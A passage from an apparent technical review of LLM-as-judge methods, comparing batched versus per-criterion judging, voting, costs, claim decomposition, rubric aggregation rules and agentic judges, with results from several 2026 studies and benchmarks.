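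Some judges may have fallen close to chance. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding set with one criterion per call. If it scored about the same on the sample, a loss of 35.4 points would leave it at about 45, below the average of 50 for random verdicts. It would be surprising if a capable model lost all ability to judge when given five questions instead of one. Formatting failures may explain part of the drop, because the researchers replaced unreadable replies with random verdicts, and one unreadable batched reply can spoil several verdicts. But about two thirds of the verdicts would have to be random to bring a score of 80 down to 60, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

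The batching test also left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the three strongest coding judges, so it is still unknown whether batching affects them. Kimi K2.6, the fourth strongest, lost about 20 points or more at every batch size, so the problem isn't confined to weak models.

### Shorter answers give a mixed result

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judging criteria in separate calls with batching them, using medical and scientific answers and two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated verdicts less consistent, also in seven. However, the reference labels were majority verdicts from three stronger language models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models rather than with people.

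The small judge became more lenient when it ruled on criteria together, while the larger judge changed much less. The small judge approved more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer failed. Its approval rate rose at every position in the rubric, and rose much more for early and middle criteria than for those near the end.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train small language models. Separate calls produced the better average result in 10 of 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small. Batching also gave identical rewards to more answers. The training method relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question, so identical rewards provide less training signal.

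Ruling on criteria together or one at a time made almost no overall difference in the comparison with the broadest range of human labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly studied classifier-like models that return probabilities without written reasoning. They also ran three ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in both modes. The judges ruled on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks and divided into nine test sets, which gave 27 comparisons between the modes.

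The batched call did better in 13 comparisons, separate calls did better in 11, and three were exactly equal. In four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero:

| Material | Judge | Accuracy with separate calls | Change when batched | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | Luna | 14.1% | +5.9 points | Together |
| Essays by English learners | Gemini | 29.8% | +6.1 points | Together |
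| Long answers to everyday questions | Luna | 71.6% | −5.3 points | Separate |
| Assistant replies | Gemini | 54.6% | −4.5 points | Separate |

With 27 comparisons, one or two would pass this test by chance even if the mode made no difference. After the researchers corrected for this, only the two essay results remained significant, and both favour the batched call. Luna's loss on the long answers also remained significant under a second test. Excluding the essays, batching changed accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and all three intervals included zero.

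The essay gains are weak evidence for batching. Luna rated the essays an average of 1.28 levels lower than the human raters did when it judged criteria separately, and 1.05 levels lower when it judged them together. Even when it judged them together, it gave the wrong level about four times in five. With batching, its accuracy rose from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

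One possible explanation for both sets of results is that batching tends to make some judges more lenient. Leniency helps a judge that is too harsh, as Luna was on the essays, but hurts one that already misses faults. It would be especially harmful on RuVerBench's coding cases, where the rare unmet criteria account for half of the score. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation, because it became slightly harsher on the essays when it judged criteria together.

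Rao and Callison-Burch also found that batching changed many verdicts without changing average accuracy much. Luna gave different verdicts in the two modes on 24.3% of the combinations, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. Some of this is randomness, because repeating the batched calls on a sample changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts, respectively. The two modes ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also have contributed. Still, the results suggest that interference occurs on short texts but corrects about as many errors as it introduces.

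### Does asking several times help?

Separate calls cost more, and a developer could spend the same money on repeated verdicts instead. In majority voting, the judge answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. If each answer is correct with probability p and the answers are independent, three votes give the correct result with probability:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three votes raises the chance of a correct result from 80% to 90% on a criterion the judge usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one it usually gets wrong. Voting reduces random errors but reinforces mistakes that the judge tends to repeat.

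RuVerBench shows that taking more votes can raise or lower a judge's score. Peng and colleagues compared one vote with three, five, seven and nine, always using one criterion per call. On reports, five votes changed scores by −0.1 to +1.1 points. On coding trajectories, the range was −0.1 to +4.3, and further votes added little for most judges. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points from three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It usually gave the wrong answer on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and more votes made those errors almost certain.

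For long coding logs, avoiding batches appears to help far more than collecting extra votes. Voting among different judges might work better than repeating one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding. On Rao and Callison-Burch's shorter material, however, the median of several judges' verdicts never significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

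### Why better rubric scores don't settle the question

Scoring many criteria may work better than giving one overall score for reasons unrelated to judging each criterion in a separate call. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in PEBench, a benchmark for prompt enhancers, which turn short requests into detailed plans for a video generator. PEBench's judge, GPT-5.4, checks each written plan against 24 criteria before the generator makes a video. Some requests contain only text, while others include a first frame, or reference images and videos.

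The table compares this judge with direct scoring by a vision-language model. Each number is the Spearman correlation with experts' rankings of the enhancers, averaged over fidelity to the request, internal consistency and quality of direction.

| Input to the enhancer | Systems ranked | Direct scoring | Rubric-based scoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11 | 0.536 | 0.894 | 0.358 |
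| Text and a first frame | 4 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Text and reference images or videos | 3 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 |

The gains are evidence for detailed rubrics over direct scoring, but not for separate calls over batched ones, which the experiment didn't compare. The rubric-based judge also had structured checklists and a formula based on the number and severity of problems. For requests with images or videos, it received a list of facts that a model had extracted from them. The text-only task showed the largest gain without such a list, so the extracted facts can't explain that result.

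The last two rows are much weaker evidence. Three systems can appear in only six orders, so a random ranking would match the experts perfectly one time in six. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Asking many narrow questions can also fail to help. In SESSE, a method from Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) at Apple, a judge writes questions based on its own past mistakes, then votes on each relevant question separately to decide which of two responses is better. At its best setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 93.3% of the time with SESSE and 94.5% with one overall verdict, a difference that wasn't significant. Two weaker judges did significantly worse with SESSE, falling from 88.0% to 82.0% and from 69.8% to 66.3%. These figures exclude pairs where the votes tied.

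At its largest setting, SESSE needs about 282 calls per example and gives Gemini no higher accuracy. The comparison with the overall verdict doesn't isolate the effect of separate calls, because that verdict didn't use SESSE's questions. But it does show that separate calls can't make up for a poor set of questions. For example, SESSE did badly on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because the judge applied irrelevant safety questions.

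### What separate calls cost

Suppose a judge checks 40 criteria on an input of 50,000 tokens, about the length of a RuVerBench coding trajectory. Checking all the criteria in one call processes the input once, while checking each in a separate call processes it 40 times, for a total of 2 million input tokens.

The bill also depends on output. Suppose the judge writes 500 tokens per criterion in either mode, or 20,000 in total. The bills that Rao and Callison-Burch report for GPT-5.6 Luna imply prices of about $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Many providers also offer prompt caching, which stores the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Luna's discount was about 90%. Leaving aside the short criteria and any fee for storing text, the costs are:

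| Design | Input | Output | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batched call | $0.010 | $0.024 | $0.034 | 1 |
| 40 calls with caching | $0.049 | $0.024 | $0.073 | 2.1 |
| 40 calls without caching | $0.400 | $0.024 | $0.424 | 12.5 |

Making forty times as many calls therefore costs between two and twelve times as much. If the batched call's output were a third shorter, as it was in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, the ratios would rise to about 2.8 and 16.

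On the shorter material, separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.6 times as much for DeepSeek at list prices. Without caching, Luna's cost ratio would have been 2.4. Cost rose less than the number of requests mainly because output made up more than half of each judge's bill, and a judge has to write about every criterion in either mode. The texts were also short, so much of each request was a fixed set of instructions, which Luna and DeepSeek could read from a cache.

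These ratios would not hold for a 50,000-token input with the same prompt layout. The prompts placed the criterion before the text, so requests about the same text stopped matching at the criterion, and Luna's requests were almost always billed at full price for the text. This mattered little for short texts, but in the example above it would raise the cost from $0.07 to $0.42. A developer should put the long output first and the criterion last, as RuVerBench's prompts do. The first call also has to store the text before the others can reuse it.

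### What might carry over to video

Nearly all of these comparisons use text. PEBench includes images and videos, but its judge grades written plans, and the experiment doesn't vary the number of criteria per call. Some of the findings should still apply to films, because a multimodal judge also writes its verdicts as text, and what it writes about the coat could influence its later verdict on the acting.

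The length of films is another reason for concern about batching. If each frame takes 250 tokens, a three-minute film at two frames per second takes 90,000, nearly twice as many as the average RuVerBench coding trajectory. But the coding cases may have been hard because the judge had to follow a sequence of actions, failures and repairs, rather than because they were long. Following such a sequence is more like checking the red coat across twenty shots than checking whether the film has a narrator, so batching may harm judgments of continuity criteria more than judgments of simple ones.

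Separate calls also can't recover evidence that frame sampling has lost. A developer could, however, use them to send different inputs for each criterion, such as more frames for a check on hands and only the audio for a check on narration. This might improve the verdicts, but it changes the evidence as well as the number of calls, and it gives up most of the savings from caching.

Grouping criteria that need the same evidence is a possible compromise. A developer might put all the sound criteria in one call and all the continuity criteria in another, much as DirectorBench divides its checkpoints among specialists. DirectorBench doesn't report results for one checkpoint per call, so it's unclear whether its groups are small enough. On RuVerBench's coding cases, putting even two criteria in a call lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 20 points.

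## When does breaking an output into parts make the verdict worse?

Judge designs differ in what they break into parts, as well as in how many criteria they check per call. Zhang compared four designs, which split the candidate answer, the reference answer, both or neither. The judge had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

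When the judge split the candidate into claims, it checked each one against the reference. When it split the reference into claims, it checked whether the candidate covered each one. When it split neither, it used a holistic rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

The questions came from three public sets, 200 from each, with two candidate answers per question. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. Zhang constructed the labels mechanically. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, which counted as fully supported. The other was a misconception on TruthfulQA, and the first half of the known answers on ASQA and QAMPARI. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

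| Questions | Judge | Split candidate | Holistic rubric | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 99.25 | 99.50 | 98.25 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.50 | 98.75 |
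| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.25 | 99.50 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.00 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.50 | 94.50 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic rubric, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored little better when they split the candidate than the 50% a judge would get by calling every answer fully supported. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

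### Why a list of claims can hide an omission

Splitting an answer into claims does not show what the answer leaves out. One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the start of work and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate gives only the first date. Splitting the candidate produces one claim, which matches the reference, so Opus 4.6 rated the answer fully supported. Splitting the reference instead produces two claims, the second of which has no match in the candidate.

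Telling the judge to consider completeness did not solve this. On a sample of 50 ASQA cases, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% when Zhang added that instruction to a prompt that split the candidate, while three versions of the holistic rubric scored between 88% and 94%.

Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic rubric on ASQA. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more for almost no gain in accuracy, because the rubric was already more than 99% accurate. Making both lists used even more tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone. Perhaps a list of confirmed claims makes the judge penalize the gaps in the other list less, but the experiment doesn't test this.

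The holistic rubric did well partly because it mentioned completeness. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judges grade security reports on simulated cloud systems with planted weaknesses. When asked for an overall verdict with no mention of completeness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed a planted weakness. Asking for an overall verdict can therefore be just as poor at catching omissions as checking a list of claims.

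### When splitting the candidate helps

Splitting the candidate works better when the fault is in something the candidate states. One TruthfulQA question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate's is the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 correctly judged the candidate unsupported when it split the candidate, but partially supported when it used the holistic rubric. Across TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate beat the rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

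Tests on database queries provide stronger evidence that splitting can reveal faults. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) presents DecoVal, which checks a query in parts. On 305 queries, a language model that judged each query as a whole found 25.1% of the faulty ones. When it judged each whole query as many times as DecoVal makes judgments, with the answers combined by the same rule, it found 34.2%. DecoVal found 14 more errors than this repeated judging did, so the extra calls don't explain all of its advantage. But the effect of splitting depends on the checking method. It raised the language model's balanced accuracy from 56.9% to 62.7% and lowered another validation method's from 60.5% to 57.4%.

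### When the label changes, so does the winner

Half of the candidate answers in ASQA were deliberately made incomplete, and splitting the reference answer into parts checks for incompleteness. This method's high score on ASQA shows that it enforces completeness, which may not be what people want.

Zhang therefore labelled 60 of the cases by hand. Nine of the new labels differed from the original ones. All nine were on ASQA, where Zhang accepted an answer as fully supported because it was correct, even though it omitted part of the reference. For example, one candidate gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution but left out its passage through Congress, which the reference also described. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 60.

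| Judge | Labels | Split candidate | Holistic rubric | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order reverses for all three judges, which shows that a design can go from best to worst when the standard changes. Under the new labels, splitting the candidate beats the rubric by only one or two cases, and the labels reflect one person's view of nine answers, so the result doesn't establish that people generally prefer splitting the candidate.

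Splitting the reference can also make a judge too strict. In another test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 answers to ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the complete versions, depending on the judge and the writer. Nobody had checked those versions, so some probably omitted something. But a good answer also doesn't need to repeat every fact in a reference.

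### What this suggests for films

These experiments use text, so applying them to films is an untested inference. Suppose the request for the film about the red coat includes a scene where the girl finds the coat at the station, but the generator never makes that scene. Checks drawn from the finished shots can all pass, because each existing shot may be well made, while a check drawn from the request would reveal that the scene is missing.

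Checks drawn from the request have the opposite weakness. They miss flaws the request doesn't mention, such as a stranger with three arms, so a judge needs checks from both sources. On ASQA, making both lists in one call did worse than splitting the reference, so separate calls may be safer, although Zhang didn't test that.

Existing systems cover parts of this. *NarrLV* (2025) describes a test for long videos that turns the prompt into questions. One of the test's three scores measures how many of the requested story events appear. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of written plans, lists wrong moves as well as requirements and scores both in the same units, so a plan can't get full marks by including everything.

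Neither kind of list can cover what its writer didn't anticipate. In the cloud security experiment, hand-written checks caught every planted flaw but none of the twelve reports that omitted an additional, real weakness. A revised rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all twelve. The equivalent for a film would be to ask whether anything else is missing or out of place.

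### How twenty good checks can reject a good film

Even when every check is reasonable, the rule that combines them can produce a bad verdict. Suppose a film must pass 20 checks, and each wrongly reports a fault in 5% of flawless films. If the errors are independent, a flawless film passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the judge rejects it 64% of the time. For the judge to reject only 5% of flawless films, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%.

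If the rule allowed one failed check, the judge would reject a flawless film 26% of the time, but it would also let more bad films through. The table assumes that a bad film has one fatal flaw, which the relevant check detects 90% of the time.

| Rule | Flawless film rejected | Film with a fatal flaw rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 checks must pass | 64% | 96% |
| At most one check may fail | 26% | 58% |
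| Two essential checks must pass | 10% | 90% |

The last rule works well here because the fatal flaw falls under one of the two essential checks. The other 18 can still contribute to a score, but failing them can't get the film rejected. *MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health advice, uses a similar compromise by letting a safety override replace the weighted average of three judges' scores.

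Asgari and colleagues' results match this arithmetic. Across 12 versions of their security rubric, multiplying the checks' individual pass rates predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within two points. One version, written by a language model, passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording had no effect.

A similar problem appeared on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked for made-up content. When the judge gave one overall verdict, it passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. Ten separate checks caught 95.0% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. One check ruled out conclusions that go beyond the source, and it failed about half of the faithful answers that had to combine several passages. When the judge read the same ten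 checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers. Reading the checks together probably let the judge overlook a minor inference, but it may also have missed more real errors.

A developer can use past verdicts to find the checks that cause good outputs to be rejected. If three checks reject a good film, each gets a third of the blame. This split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. If the checks are added to the rubric one at a time in random order, the verdict changes when the first of the three is added, and each is equally likely to be first. Asgari and colleagues calculated that 92 model-written checks shared the blame for rejecting 34 of 36 correct reports. The 72 hand-written checks shared the blame for only one. Many of the model-written checks required things that weren't part of the task, such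 as advice on how to fix a weakness.

### Comparing the aggregation rules

Averaging the checks avoids rejecting a film over one false alarm, but it can also hide a fatal flaw, as it did with the one ruined shot among twenty. A fatal flaw that fails only one of 20 equally weighted checks lowers the score by just 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone makes a flawless film's average vary by about as much (a standard deviation of 0.049).

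The next table compares four rules on three invented films, with each check scored from 0 to 1. The weighted mean gives half the weight to the plot check and divides the rest equally among the other checks.

| Scores on 20 checks | Mean | Weighted mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| B: plot 0.1, the rest 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C: plot and nine others 1.0, ten 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

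The mean ranks film B first despite its ruined plot. The weighted mean corrects this, but only because the developer knew in advance that the plot mattered most. The minimum, which CIGEval uses, also puts B last. But it ignores the number of faults, so film C would get 0.50 whether it had one mediocre score or ten. The product, which NeuS-V uses across video frames, counts every fault but gives film A just 0.12 for twenty good scores. When every check is a yes-or-no question, the minimum and the product give the same result, and an output passes only if it passes every check.

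The minimum is also sensitive to minor faults. In a human study for *Co-Director* (2026), a system that makes story videos, the judge penalised brief visual glitches that people often found less disruptive during normal playback. Under a minimum rule, one such glitch could decide the whole score.

A weighted mean can include penalties too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a toolkit for building judges, use this formula when a rubric has some positive weights:

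score = Σ(w × v) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault, and v is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it doesn't. The toolkit keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the positive weights total 10 and a film earns 9 points but loses 5 for a fault, it scores 0.4.

The weights printed in a rubric don't fully determine how much each criterion matters. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a 16-criterion rubric in which one criterion allows only 0 or 5 points. Such a criterion can separate two similar essays by 5 points, while one with intermediate levels might separate them by 1.

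When ranking outputs, small changes to how the verdicts are averaged may make little difference. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the verdicts on each criterion fixed and compared four weighted or hierarchical averages. Accuracy in choosing the better of two responses ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with the other. This is consistent with the large effect in the security experiment. All four rules let strengths make up for weaknesses, and a rule that is too strict on both responses may still choose the right one. With a pass mark, a rule that is too strict can fail a response that should pass.

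### What happens when errors are correlated

The 64% figure assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, but twenty checks on the same backbone may share a weakness. Suppose they form four independent groups of five, and the checks in each group always err together, perhaps because they rely on the same blurred frames. A flawless film then fails the all-must-pass rule only 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. If all twenty always erred together, it would fail 5% of the time.

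Correlation has the opposite effect on an average. With the same four groups, the standard deviation of a flawless film's score rises from 0.05 to 0.11, because one mistake now removes the points for five checks. Correlation also makes duplicate checks less useful. If two checks each miss a blue coat 10% of the time, they both miss it 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always err together.

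The accurate predictions in the security experiment suggest that false alarms there were close to independent. Errors in judging style may not be. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, found that a model's overall score sometimes matched human scores for a particular aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. Part of the reason is that good writers tend to do well on everything. But a halo effect could produce the same pattern, in which case several criterion scores would mostly repeat one general impression.

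### Qualities that belong to the whole

Some qualities are hard to find in any one part. A film can drag even when every shot has a sensible length, because good pacing depends on how much each shot matters to the story. A punchline can be well written and well acted but fail because the film has already given it away.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that the dimensions of creative work are tightly linked, and that a rubric fixes its list of dimensions before anyone knows what an original work will do well. *QUIET* (2026) adds that a weighted sum ignores interactions between dimensions. For example, slow editing may suit a farewell scene but ruin a chase, so it has no fixed value. This second objection is to the weighted sum rather than to decomposition, since another aggregation rule could account for interactions.

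*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how fully written criteria can capture people's shared taste. The researchers used automatic methods to find criteria that predicted real choices, such as votes for stories on Reddit. One model then predicted the choices from the criterion scores alone, while a fuller model could also learn from the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first model scored 0.665 for story votes and the fuller model 0.792. The criteria captured about 57% of the fuller model's improvement over guessing.

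More complicated ways of combining the criteria, including ones that allow interactions between them, didn't close the gap. This suggests that the main problem was information missing from the criteria rather than a poor formula. However, the fuller model had learned from human votes, so a judge that is only asked for an overall score may also miss that information.

Spangher and colleagues found humour easier to describe than they expected. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, and misdirection was among the strongest criteria. The result covers written jokes, not the timing of filmed ones, but it suggests that a quality may be divisible into parts even when it seems subjective.

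In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two whole documents, they chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with a detailed rubric, that document got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. All eight judge models in the study also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

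Part of this advantage may come from comparing two documents rather than from judging the whole document. The study didn't ask for an overall score on a single document, which would have separated the two effects. The better documents were also usually longer, and a follow-up that reversed this suggested that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences in quality, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

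*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared one overall rating with separate yes-or-no questions. The overall rating agreed better with people on how well a response followed instructions. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.536 for the overall rating and 0.464 for the share of questions answered yes. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share may have done worse because it counts minor and major requirements equally. On essays, neither approach was consistently better.

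Separate checks can still make rankings depend less on the choice of judge. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to rank 16 chatbots. With overall scores, the two judges that differed most gave only seven chatbots the same rank. That number rose to 14 with yes-or-no criteria, and to 16 after the researchers removed unhelpful criteria. They chose which criteria to remove partly from the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots, so 14 is the fairer result. Even that result measures only agreement among the judges, which could all be wrong in the same way.

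An overall judgment can be one of the checks, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. *FilMaster* (2025) includes a five-level scale for narrative pacing alongside its other criteria. *EvoState* (2026) scores narrative only for the whole video, since a single clip can't show whether the story progresses. *REEL* (2026) judges shots and the story in separate calls, and the story judge receives four frames from every shot in order. *CineForge* (2026) uses evidence from the full episode as well as from 150-second and 30-second windows.

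Narrower checks can also benefit from broader context. Qian and colleagues edited correct responses to break known criteria, then asked two judges to find exactly which ones. Telling the judge which broader quality each criterion belonged to improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Letting the judge first choose which of these qualities to inspect lowered accuracy in all six, by up to 7.5 points, because the judge never checked the criteria under the qualities it skipped.

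An overall check may barely affect the score if its weight is small. If humour is one of twenty equally weighted checks, a comedy that nobody finds funny can still score 0.95. Giving humour half the weight would lower that to 0.50, but the score would then depend heavily on a single verdict about the whole film.

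## Do agentic judges outperform plain judges?

In direct comparisons, replacing a plain, single-pass judge with an agentic one has produced results ranging from a gain of 40 points to a loss of almost 10. The results vary mainly because the studies gave the plain judge different amounts of evidence and because some tools worked better than others. Some of the plain judges also had poor instructions, which made the agentic ones look better.

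### Judging software projects

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the agentic judge under the name "Agent-as-a-Judge", in a paper of the same title. They had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI development tasks, such as training a model to forecast a shop's sales and presenting the results on a web page. The tasks have 365 requirements in total. Three experts, all co-authors of the paper, checked every requirement separately and then debated their disagreements until they reached consensus.

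The table shows how often each judge agreed with that consensus. In one version of the test, the judges also received the coding agent's execution trace.

| Coding agent | Plain | Agentic | Plain, with trace | Agentic, with trace | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 68.9% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 86.6% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 70.8% | 90.2% | 85.7% |

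The agentic judge averaged 88% without the traces and 90% with them, while the plain judge averaged 70% in both cases. The agentic judge did about as well as a single expert. The experts had an advantage in this comparison because their own votes helped form the consensus.

However, the plain judge was a weak baseline. OpenHands met 43% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the consensus 57% of the time, only three points less than the plain judge did without the trace. MetaGPT met 22%, so the same judge would have agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the plain judge with the trace.

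Zhuge and colleagues also added the agentic judge's components one at a time and tested each version on OpenHands. A model that only answered questions about the requirements scored 65.0%. The score rose to 76.0% with a map of the project's files, 82.2% when the judge could also read the files, and 90.4% when it could also locate the ones relevant to each requirement. This last component only directed the judge to files it could already read, which suggests that choosing the right evidence can matter as much as having access to it.

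Planning and memory didn't help. Versions with these components scored 88.5% and 88.0%, compared with 90.2% before they were added. The drops amount to six and eight requirements out of 365, which could be chance. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that having an accepted requirement in memory made the judge too likely to accept the next. Earlier verdicts in a batched call can influence later ones in a similar way.

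### Checking what an agent did

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a wider range of work. It has 155 tasks and 516 execution traces from agents that searched the web, managed files and databases, or edited office documents. The plain judge read the trace, while the agentic judge could also open web pages, query the files and databases, or click through the document as the agent had left it.

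In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. The plain judge replied that it couldn't confirm the date. The agentic judge opened the report's web page and found that the date was 19 September.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of approved work that is actually good, with recall, the share of good work that the judge approves:

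F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tools raised F1 (on a 0 to 100 scale) from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, an average gain of 13 points. The next table breaks down the results for GPT-5 mini, and its last two columns give balanced accuracy, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Work being judged | F1, plain | F1, agentic | Balanced accuracy, plain | Balanced accuracy, agentic |
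|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web searches | 60.8 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 70.6 |
| Deep web searches | 68.4 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 67.7 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 68.3 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 83.3 |

The agentic judge did better than the plain judge in every row on both measures, but F1 makes its advantage on slides look especially large. Half of the slide traces were successful, so approving every slide trace would give 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7. The plain judge scored 45.1 because it rejected two thirds of the successful traces. The agentic judge rejected 29% of them. Both judges approved about 15% of the failed traces.

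Part of that change may come from the instructions. The plain judge's instructions for office documents were to look for errors and inconsistencies in the execution. The agentic judge's much longer instructions were to judge the final result and ignore mistakes that the agent had later corrected. A trace with one wrong click that the agent soon undid could therefore fail under the plain judge's instructions and pass under the agentic judge's. Giving the plain judge the same instructions as the agentic judge would show how much of the gain depends on tools.

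Agentic judges did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks when it could use tools. GPT-5 mini fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on broad web searches when the researchers used a different agent framework, ReAct, which makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. A stronger plain judge could also beat a weaker agentic one. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1 overall, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools but lower than DeepSeek V3.2 with tools.

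Most of the remaining mistakes happened after the judge had called a suitable tool. In 78% to 100% of these errors, depending on the kind of work, DeepSeek misread the tool's output or reasoned wrongly from it. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge found every duplicate, noticed that the agent had left one copy of each in its old place, and recognised that this violated a strict reading of the task. It still passed the work, calling the agent's interpretation defensible.

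### Choosing between two finished answers

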